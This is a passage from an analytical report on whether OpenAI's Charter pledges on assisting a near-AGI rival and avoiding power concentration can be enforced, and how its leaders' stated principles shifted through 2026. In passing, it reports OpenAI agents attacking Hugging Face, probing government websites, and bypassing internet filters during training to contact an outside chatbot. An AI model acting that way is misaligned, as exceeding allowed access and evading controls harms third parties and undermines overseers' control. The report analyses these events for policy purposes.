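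The case also suggests that Bonta's right to information is less useful than it looks. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "just a smattering of publicly available information". If OpenAI did withhold details of past accidents, it is unlikely to volunteer a private estimate that a rival will probably build AGI within two years.

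Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each incident once, the fines for 80 incidents and two defendants would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

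A settlement might do more to enforce the Charter than a judgment. Bonta obtained the 2025 commitment to publish the Charter by negotiating, and he could ask for a written procedure for carrying out the pledge to assist a rival near AGI in return for ending this case. A judge ruling on unsafe tests would have little reason to order such a procedure.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued as a donor, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by misusing assets dedicated to a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the 2025 restructuring.

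Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it uses their gifts unless they attached conditions or kept some right in the money. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before a trial and left open whether Musk's donations gave him standing. According to the 80,000 Hours account of her order, she seemed sympathetic to his objections if he did have standing. She noted that Altman and Brockman had said they had no intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in late April 2026.

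On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The parties disputed whether Musk had sued in time. He filed the case in August 2024. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cutoff dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk argued that he did not understand what OpenAI was becoming until 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner.

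The jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a competing business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

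Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

The verdict would not necessarily prevent a later suit over the Charter. Musk sued too late because the change he complained about had begun years earlier, whereas a refusal to assist a qualifying rival would be a new event with its own deadline for suing. A donor would still need standing, and anyone who gave before April 2018 would struggle to argue that the published Charter had persuaded them. A former law clerk who commented on the 80,000 Hours interview pointed out that courts do not generally hold a government's delay in suing against it.

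If the jurors had reached the merits, the Charter would have been mixed evidence for Musk. Its lines on duty to humanity and conflicts of interest support the idea that donors were paying for a public purpose. But the Charter doesn't promise that OpenAI will remain a nonprofit, and Musk didn't object when Altman sent him the draft.

The lawsuit did more to expose information than to enforce anything. It produced Sutskever's testimony about the proposed merger with Anthropic and documents about executives' investments in companies that deal with OpenAI. But Musk was a poor representative of the public because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyer called the case a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a rival.

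### Shareholders

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. The claimants must between them own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own either 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

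At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion, so before a listing only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could bring such a case. After a listing, 200 people who each owned $10,000 of shares could bring one together, so campaigners willing to buy shares could sue for the first time.

Shareholders who sued would find it hard to win. Dorff and Whitmer note that Delaware law lets the board of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, and judges rarely overrule informed directors who have no personal interest in a decision. The typical shareholder would also want the board to put profit first. *Not for Private Gain* warned in April 2025 that the only people able to challenge the board's balance between profit and purpose would have strong financial reasons to tip it towards profit.

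Shareholder suits are therefore more likely to obstruct the assist pledge than to enforce it. If OpenAI Group lent a rival its computers, investors could accuse the directors of ignoring investors' interests. The directors' best defence would be the rule that they may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. A shareholder who wanted OpenAI to keep the pledge could try to use the same rule, arguing that the directors had considered profit when they refused to help. The shareholder would then be alleging a breach of the company's certificate rather than a poor balancing of interests, so the 2% threshold might not apply. The argument is untested, and the shareholder would need minutes or emails showing what the directors had discussed.

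The power clause is even harder to enforce through a shareholder suit, because a company that gains power over its market or its government customers usually becomes more valuable. Shareholders might object to a contract that damaged OpenAI's reputation, but a judge would probably treat signing it as an ordinary business decision.

### Consumer-protection agencies

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. States have similar laws. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and other users, according to the Associated Press.

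A company that makes a promise sincerely and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. A regulator would have a better case if OpenAI's leaders had already decided never to assist a rival but kept the pledge on the website. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the pledge affected consumers' choices, and few people are likely to subscribe to ChatGPT because of it.

The power clause may matter to more people, since some customers care whether a company helps governments monitor people. But "unduly" is so vague that OpenAI could defend almost any contract as consistent with the clause. Its leaders also tend to state their views on power as beliefs. The Los Angeles Times quotes Altman and Pachocki as writing that a safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", and a regulator would struggle to prove that they don't believe it. By contrast, the claim that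 OpenAI constantly watched its experimental tests is a statement of fact, which Bonta can check against the company's records. A specific promise, such as OpenAI's ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance, would be easier to enforce in this way than the Charter.

The FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories by the end of September, and an official said the agency's concern was the danger to consumers (Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, were also seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to the *Report Card*.

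The FTC would be an odd enforcer of OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival, because it also enforces competition law. Its consumer protection lawyers would press OpenAI to stop competing with the rival, while its antitrust lawyers might want to block the resulting deal.

### Employees

In April 2025, twelve former employees, represented by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief in support of Musk's challenge to the restructuring. According to Obsolete, they argued that nonprofit control was fundamental to OpenAI's mission and had helped it recruit people who thought they were building AI for humanity rather than shareholders. They filed as friends of the court, outsiders who offer a judge their views, so the brief gave them no claim of their own.

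One of them, Todor Markov, wrote in a declaration filed with the brief that he had left after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders. He had concluded that they used the Charter as a "smokescreen" to attract and keep idealistic staff while it did nothing to check the company's growth. This is one former employee's opinion, and it doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere in 2018.

Independent reporting suggests that staff took the Charter seriously. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that OpenAI considered how well employees had absorbed the Charter when it set their pay. OpenAI therefore can't easily claim later that nobody should have relied on the document.

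An employee who turned down a better offer because of the Charter could try to sue for compensation. The Charter's vague wording would make the case harder to win, and the employee would have trouble proving a loss if OpenAI had given them shares that rose in value. Even if the employee won, a court would be more likely to award them money than to order OpenAI to help a rival.

Employees have more power outside court. They could try to enforce either promise by threatening to leave, as they did in November 2023 to get Altman reinstated. A group of researchers who believed that a rival met the Charter's condition for assistance could also resign and join it, which would provide some of the promised assistance without OpenAI's consent.

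Employees have financial reasons not to enforce the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Obsolete points out that the staff revolt happened when employees' sale of billions of dollars in shares was in doubt. Stopping would threaten those shares again. Employees may be more willing to defend the promise on concentration of power, since refusing one contract costs them less. Staff were among the critics of the Pentagon agreement, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days.

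### Campaign groups

The campaigners behind *Not For Private Gain* and the *Report Card* have no general right to sue on humanity's behalf, so they try to persuade people who do. This has sometimes worked. Less than a month after the *Not For Private Gain* letter of April 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Dorff and Whitmer say it was responding to concerns from both the attorneys general and civil society. Whitmer helped organise the letter, so he has a reason to credit the campaign. The attorneys general probably mattered more, because they had the power to block the plan.

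In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's completed restructuring contrary to its charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. It also asked OpenAI to publish any information about how it would carry out the assist pledge. This would be useful because outsiders could spot a breach of a written procedure much more easily than a breach of a vague commitment.

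The *Report Card* is harsher. It argues that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under the new structure, and that the first year proved this. Its evidence about overlapping boards is strong and easy to check, but other parts are weaker. It criticises OpenAI for removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, although only the description in its tax filings changed. It also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources, but the text contains no such requirement.

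OpenAI (2025) responded to an earlier petition from a different group by telling Bonta that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It said it was complying, and would keep complying, with all its legal obligations. OpenAI has been more willing to accept outside control since the Hugging Face attack. The *Report Card* acknowledges that the company asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law. Such a law would give the state a clearer basis for action than the Charter does, but it would not require OpenAI to help a competitor.

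### The power to compel and the power to embarrass

In the table, the power to compel means the ability to force a decision on OpenAI, in court or by other means. The power to embarrass means the ability to damage OpenAI's reputation if it breaks a promise. The ratings are rough judgments based on each enforcer's powers and record.

| Enforcer | Power clause: compel | Power clause: embarrass | Assist pledge: compel | Assist pledge: embarrass |
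|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Strong on paper, but nine of 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Strong if directors object or resign publicly | Strong on paper, with the same conflict and a large financial loss | Strong if the board declares that a rival qualifies |
| Attorneys general | Moderate; weak for classified contracts | Strong | Weak; could probably make directors consider it, not carry it out | Strong |
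| Musk and other donors | Weak; standing is uncertain | Moderate, through documents and testimony | Weak; standing is uncertain | Moderate, but Musk owns a competitor |
| Shareholders | Weak | Moderate after a public listing | Weak, and more likely to oppose it | Weak |
| Consumer-protection agencies | Weak, unless OpenAI makes a specific false claim | Moderate | Very weak | Weak |
| Employees | Moderate; they can refuse work or leave | Strong | Moderate; they can join the rival, but their shares give them a reason to stay | Strong |
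| Campaign groups | None, unless they buy enough shares to sue | Moderate | None, unless they buy enough shares to sue | Moderate |

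## What OpenAI's leaders have said about the promises since 2018

OpenAI's leaders have often talked about concentrated power, especially in 2026. They have mentioned the pledge to assist a rival near AGI less often. Altman cited it as a safeguard in 2023 but left it out of the principles he published in 2026.

### The assist pledge from 2018 to 2023

Not For Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2017, a year before the Charter, that "the only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole". In 2018, he said that OpenAI had published the Charter so that people could hold the organization to account.

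Brockman came closer to the reasoning behind the pledge. He said the "true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity" and that OpenAI's goal "isn't to be the ones to build it". Someone could agree with this and still believe that OpenAI was the safest laboratory to build AGI. The remark explains why OpenAI might step aside, but not what would persuade Brockman that it should.

Altman's February 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, contains the clearest public mention of the pledge by one of OpenAI's leaders. Altman wrote that the company had tried to structure itself so that its incentives matched a good outcome, and he gave three examples. The first was the Charter's clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing them. The second was the cap on investors' returns, meant to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited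 profit. The third was the nonprofit, which could override commercial interests and even cancel OpenAI's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

Altman was therefore using the pledge to reassure the public when ChatGPT was three months old and OpenAI was attracting far more attention than before. The pledge is the only one of the three safeguards that has survived unchanged, and OpenAI has never published a procedure for carrying it out.

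In the same essay, Altman wanted every advanced developer to undergo independent audits before releasing new systems and to follow public standards for when to stop a training run. He also thought the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Three months later, in OpenAI's post on superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that the leading developers join one project or accept a common limit on yearly progress. They suggested that companies could begin before any government required it.

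The 2023 proposals address the same danger as the pledge. Under the pledge, OpenAI stops competing while a rival continues, whereas the proposals would have all the leading developers slow down or combine, without any of them having to withdraw in favour of another. Altman didn't present the proposals as a replacement for the pledge, which he had cited with approval only three months earlier.

The small number of prominent mentions does not prove that OpenAI's leaders had stopped thinking about the pledge. They may well have discussed it elsewhere, in interviews, staff meetings or evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever did not mention the Charter when he described the 2023 merger talks under oath, but he was answering a lawyer's questions about a crisis.

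### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman began with a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He preferred the second, and said OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

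The mission is the same as in the Charter. Most of the commitments are different.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will "resist" the potential of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few"; this comes first |
| Who decides about AI | No commitment on public decision-making | Key decisions should go through democratic processes, "not just" AI laboratories |
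| Duty and conflicts of interest | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; OpenAI will minimise conflicts of interest | Neither commitment appears |
| Success by another developer | OpenAI's mission is fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI | No equivalent |
| A rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing with a qualifying project and assist it | No equivalent |
| Work with other developers | Cooperation with research and policy institutions | OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |
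| OpenAI's own growth | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have influence | Heavy spending on computing serves universal prosperity |
| Changes of principle | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change |

The new wording on power is broader than the old in some ways. "Resist" could include acting against concentration that others cause, while "avoid enabling" limits only what OpenAI itself contributes. Altman also dropped "unduly", which had allowed for some concentration. And he names companies as the possible holders of excessive power, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the promise covers only its customers, as the narrow reading of the Charter would allow.

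However, the new wording is harder to break. A person can check, at least in principle, whether OpenAI sold a government the means to escape elections. A failure to "resist the potential" of a technology is much harder to identify, because OpenAI could point to almost any effort in the right direction. A company could give everyone a free chatbot, sign a contract that gave one ruler unchecked power, and still claim to be resisting on balance.

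Altman's closest statement to the assist pledge appears under "Resilience". He expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety, alignment or social problems "before proceeding further with our work". This implies that OpenAI might hold back its own research. The statement could also apply where the pledge does not, such as when a danger appears while several laboratories are equally advanced.

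But Altman worded his 2026 statement as an expectation and gave no condition that would oblige OpenAI to act. He also assumed that OpenAI would carry on once the developers had dealt with the problem, which the Charter does not assume. A two-month safety conference followed by a return to full speed would satisfy his statement but fall far short of what OpenAI promised in 2018.

Under "Adaptability", Altman explained why he wants to be able to revise OpenAI's positions. He gave the example of GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019 because it worried about the effects. He now calls that worry misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from the results. He may see the pledge as another product of that more anxious period, but he doesn't say so. The example is a limited guide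 to AGI, because overestimating GPT-2's danger only delayed its release by a few months, while underestimating the danger of a much more powerful system might be impossible to correct.

### Whether OpenAI explained the omission

Altman doesn't mention the Charter or the pledge in the principles, so he gives no reason for leaving the pledge out. The next day, Desmarais (2026) noted the omission in a Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, and reported no explanation from the company. OpenAI might have given one elsewhere, but in a less visible place than the principles, where it promised to be transparent about such changes.

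Desmarais reported the omission under a heading that said OpenAI would "no longer step aside". The heading goes further than the evidence, because a company can publish new principles without cancelling an older promise, and OpenAI kept the Charter on its website. A copy of the page from 16 August 2026 contains both promises, and its introduction still describes the Charter as the principles "we use" to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain also found the pledge there in September.

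Yet in the public policy agenda it published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to how it builds AI and engages in public policy. For several months, the company had two documents online that it described in much the same way, but only the Charter contained the pledge about what OpenAI would do if a rival such as Anthropic came within two years of AGI.

OpenAI can avoid explaining itself only as long as nobody makes it say whether its 2026 principles replaced the Charter. If the Charter still applies, there was no change to explain, but the assist pledge still applies too, and OpenAI's leaders should be willing to say how they would carry it out. If they regard the principles as a replacement, they owe the public the explanation that Altman promised in that same document.

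The trial of Musk's lawsuit may have been a factor. Altman published the principles shortly before it began, as The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* pointed out. With a jury about to hear that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the company had good reason to restate that mission publicly, and its lawyers would have had good reason to avoid discussing which old promises it still meant to keep. There is no direct evidence that the trial affected the text, and a company could easily want new principles after eight years of growth.

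### The promise about power in 2026

Altman had already given his fullest explanation of the problem two weeks earlier, in a personal blog post written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. He compared the struggle over AGI to the "ring of power" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts the people who want it. He said the ring stood for the "totalizing philosophy" of "being the one to control AGI" (quoted in PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'*), not for AGI itself.

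Altman's solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He saw two ways to do this: giving individuals more power and keeping the democratic system in control. OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder", he wrote, "but not to have all the power". He also said he was proud of resisting Musk's attempt to gain control of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

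In April 2026 Altman, like Brockman, rejected the idea that OpenAI must be the one to have AGI, but their remarks suggest different remedies. OpenAI could reduce the danger of the wrong people building AGI first by helping more careful people win, but if the danger is that anyone at all controls AGI, helping a rival win only changes who controls it. Someone who holds Altman's view therefore has a principled reason to dislike the assist pledge, at least in the form of a merger. Altman has not publicly given this as his reason for omitting it.

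Altman kept warning about concentration of power for the rest of the year. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman warns against ‘very bad’ AI monopolies* reports that in July he described the central question of the moment as a choice between "AI authoritarianism or liberty". In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In September he repeated the warning at the United Nations Security Council, where he spoke of a small number of companies or countries, a description that includes OpenAI as well as its competitors and foreign governments.

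His main remedy is to give people wide access to AI. In June, he and Pachocki published a plan with three goals. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* lists them as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy, and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. In *Built for broad benefit*, published the same month, OpenAI said it wanted to empower people broadly and did not want to see power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". It said a world with widely distributed power would be safer because more people could help build defences against AI's risks.

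Access does spread some kinds of power. A small firm that can afford expert legal or engineering advice is in a better position against a large one, and a citizen with a capable AI assistant can read a thousand-page budget. If an attacker uses AI to find weaknesses in hospital computers, hospitals are better protected if they all have an equally good model to fix those weaknesses.

But using a system is different from controlling it. OpenAI trains its leading models, decides what they refuse and can withdraw them. A billion people with a personal AGI from the same company would depend on that company's decisions. OpenAI could also keep its most powerful system to itself for months while the public used an older one. Davidson and colleagues worried about this kind of exclusive access, and the June plan makes that concern more important, because an automated researcher could help OpenAI improve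 its private systems faster than its public ones.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* made a similar criticism of the April document. It noted that Altman offered access as the alternative to concentrated power and did not mention a market with many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. It also questioned how democratic decisions about AI would work when AI companies were spending millions on political campaigns. Altman said in April that OpenAI would work within the democratic process even when it was slow and messy. That commits OpenAI to obeying the outcome but doesn't limit how much the company may spend to influence it.

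Altman's emphasis on safety also changed over the summer. In July he said that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety, it had lost in the long run. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he described two catastrophes to avoid, a loss of human control to AI, which he called "unacceptable", and extraordinary power in too few hands. In posts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that avoiding both meant "walking a narrow middle path". The obvious way to reduce one risk can increase the other. A single tightly guarded project would be easier to monitor but would concentrate power, while thousands of independent developers would spread power but be almost impossible to supervise.

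In October, Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The headline mentions an endgame in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI developers depend on. The leader would then be forcing other laboratories to stop, whereas under the assist pledge those that are behind stop voluntarily. Altman attributed the proposals to the industry, so his account of them doesn't show that he favoured any. Later that month he explained on a podcast why he opposed a single superintelligence, as Parekh noted in his newsletter.

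### Competition as a protection

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman offered competition between companies as a new way to prevent concentration of power. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They supported an industry where many companies could succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quoted that line.

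This fills the gap that The Decoder found in April. If several strong companies sell AI, customers and governments can leave one that abuses its position, which limits OpenAI's power without relying on its good intentions. Competition is a better safeguard than access alone. It also justifies OpenAI's staying in the market, which the company would want to do anyway.

In the Charter, OpenAI treated competition late in AGI development as the danger and offered to reduce it by ceasing to compete. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman instead wanted developers to keep competing under different rules, and they proposed two principles for shared standards. First, the industry should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a developer whose models reach certain capability thresholds should have to show that it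 has adequate safeguards before going further.

They still worried about haste. They argued that standards must be shared so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones, the problem Askell and colleagues described in 2019. They disagreed with the Charter about what to do about that problem.

The *Racing to the Precipice* model gives some support to the newer approach. In the earlier five-team example, the risk of disaster was 80%. If one team withdraws, the risk falls only to 75%. If all five stay but must meet a safety level of at least 0.9, it falls to 10%, because the rule stops each team from taking the greater risks it would prefer. A common standard can therefore reduce the risk far more than one company's withdrawal when there are many competitors.

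That result depends on the rule being enforced. A team that could secretly ignore it would have a better chance of winning, and the other teams would soon suspect this. Altman and Brockman acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Companies would need a common test before they could share a threshold, and the best measure Altman and Brockman could offer was perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. They proposed using it with other tests to set the thresholds, and OpenAI began publishing its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

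Their uncertainty about rivals also matters for the assist pledge. If OpenAI doesn't know how carefully Anthropic or Google works, it can't say with confidence that either is "safety-conscious". Information such as audits and comparable measures of progress would make common standards enforceable and the pledge easier to carry out.

The November post also resembles the Charter. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control over the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. The company had accepted in 2018 that it might not be the one to build AGI, and in 2026 it accepted that superintelligence might never be built. The newer commitment leaves OpenAI's position among its competitors unchanged, even though it sounds more demanding, because they would all have to hold back for the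 same reason. It doesn't cover a case in which a rival can build the system safely and OpenAI can't.

### Pauses and common standards compared with the pledge

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed the September pause to an agent that had bypassed internet filters during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

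The company said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and there is evidence that the security work disrupted its business. Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" so that the engineers could secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These decisions show that OpenAI can halt important work when its leaders think the danger is serious enough, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before 2026.

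OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that it would keep its pledge to assist a rival near AGI. It paused because of failures in its own systems, which also exposed it to investigations and lawsuits, and it never had to conclude that a competitor should reach AGI first. It decided for itself when to resume, and by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | September pause | Common standards | Assist pledge |
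|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | Security failures at OpenAI | A model reaches an agreed threshold | A qualifying rival nears AGI first |
| Who slows down | OpenAI | Any developer at the threshold | OpenAI |
| Effect on a rival | More time to catch up or move ahead | The same limits as OpenAI | One competitor fewer, and OpenAI's help |
| When it ends | OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | The developer shows adequate safeguards | The Charter gives no end |

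In September, Altman wrote that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping". He expected rapid progress to continue, though somewhat more slowly than OpenAI could otherwise manage, and said that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. He went a little further at the Security Council, saying that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Under that rule, OpenAI might have to cancel a training run, but it would still not have to lend its researchers to a competitor.

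A pause without assistance can work against the pledge's purpose. If OpenAI stops for two months and a careless developer doesn't, the careless one gains ground. Altman and Brockman answer that everyone should slow down by the same rules. That is sensible if the rules exist, but in November 2026 they were still a proposal. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their public calls for a slower pace.

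The pledge and common standards could also work together. Standards might keep the field careful while several laboratories were evenly matched. If one of them then pulled far ahead while meeting the standards, OpenAI would have good evidence that the leader was safety-conscious, and the remaining competitors would have little to gain from chasing it. OpenAI could therefore support common standards and keep the pledge for that case.

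### Adaptation or abandonment

A sympathetic reader can see the change as adaptation. In 2018 OpenAI's leaders were thinking about DeepMind, and a promise to step aside for one clear leader made sense in a race between two. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together, with other developers in the United States and China behind them. One company's withdrawal would do less good in such a field, and a merger of two leaders would concentrate power, which OpenAI had promised not to do. The ideas that replaced the pledge also go back to 2023, when Altman proposed shared limits, audits and standards for stopping training runs. OpenAI had much less to lose by keeping the pledge then.

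On the less generous reading, OpenAI stopped talking about a pledge it no longer wanted to keep. Keeping it would have meant giving up far more than in 2018. The new principles omit some of the commitments most inconvenient for a large company, including the duty to humanity and the promise to minimise conflicts of interest. The commitments that remain are mostly compatible with selling more AI to more people. Common standards would also burden OpenAI less than the pledge, because they would restrict its rivals too.

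The adaptation argument explains why Altman came to prefer common standards, but not why he said nothing about the pledge. If OpenAI thought a field of many laboratories had made the pledge obsolete, he could have said so in a paragraph, and he had just promised to explain such changes. A crowded field also doesn't make the pledge hard to keep, since it would apply only if a rival pulled ahead. The difficulty is in telling people who are about to buy shares that OpenAI might one day stop competing.

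That makes the second reading a somewhat more convincing explanation of the silence, but it doesn't show bad faith. Leaders can neglect an old promise without deciding to break it, and OpenAI left the text online. Altman and Brockman could remove much of the doubt by saying what OpenAI would do if Anthropic or Google became the clear favourite to build AGI and had met every standard they proposed in November.
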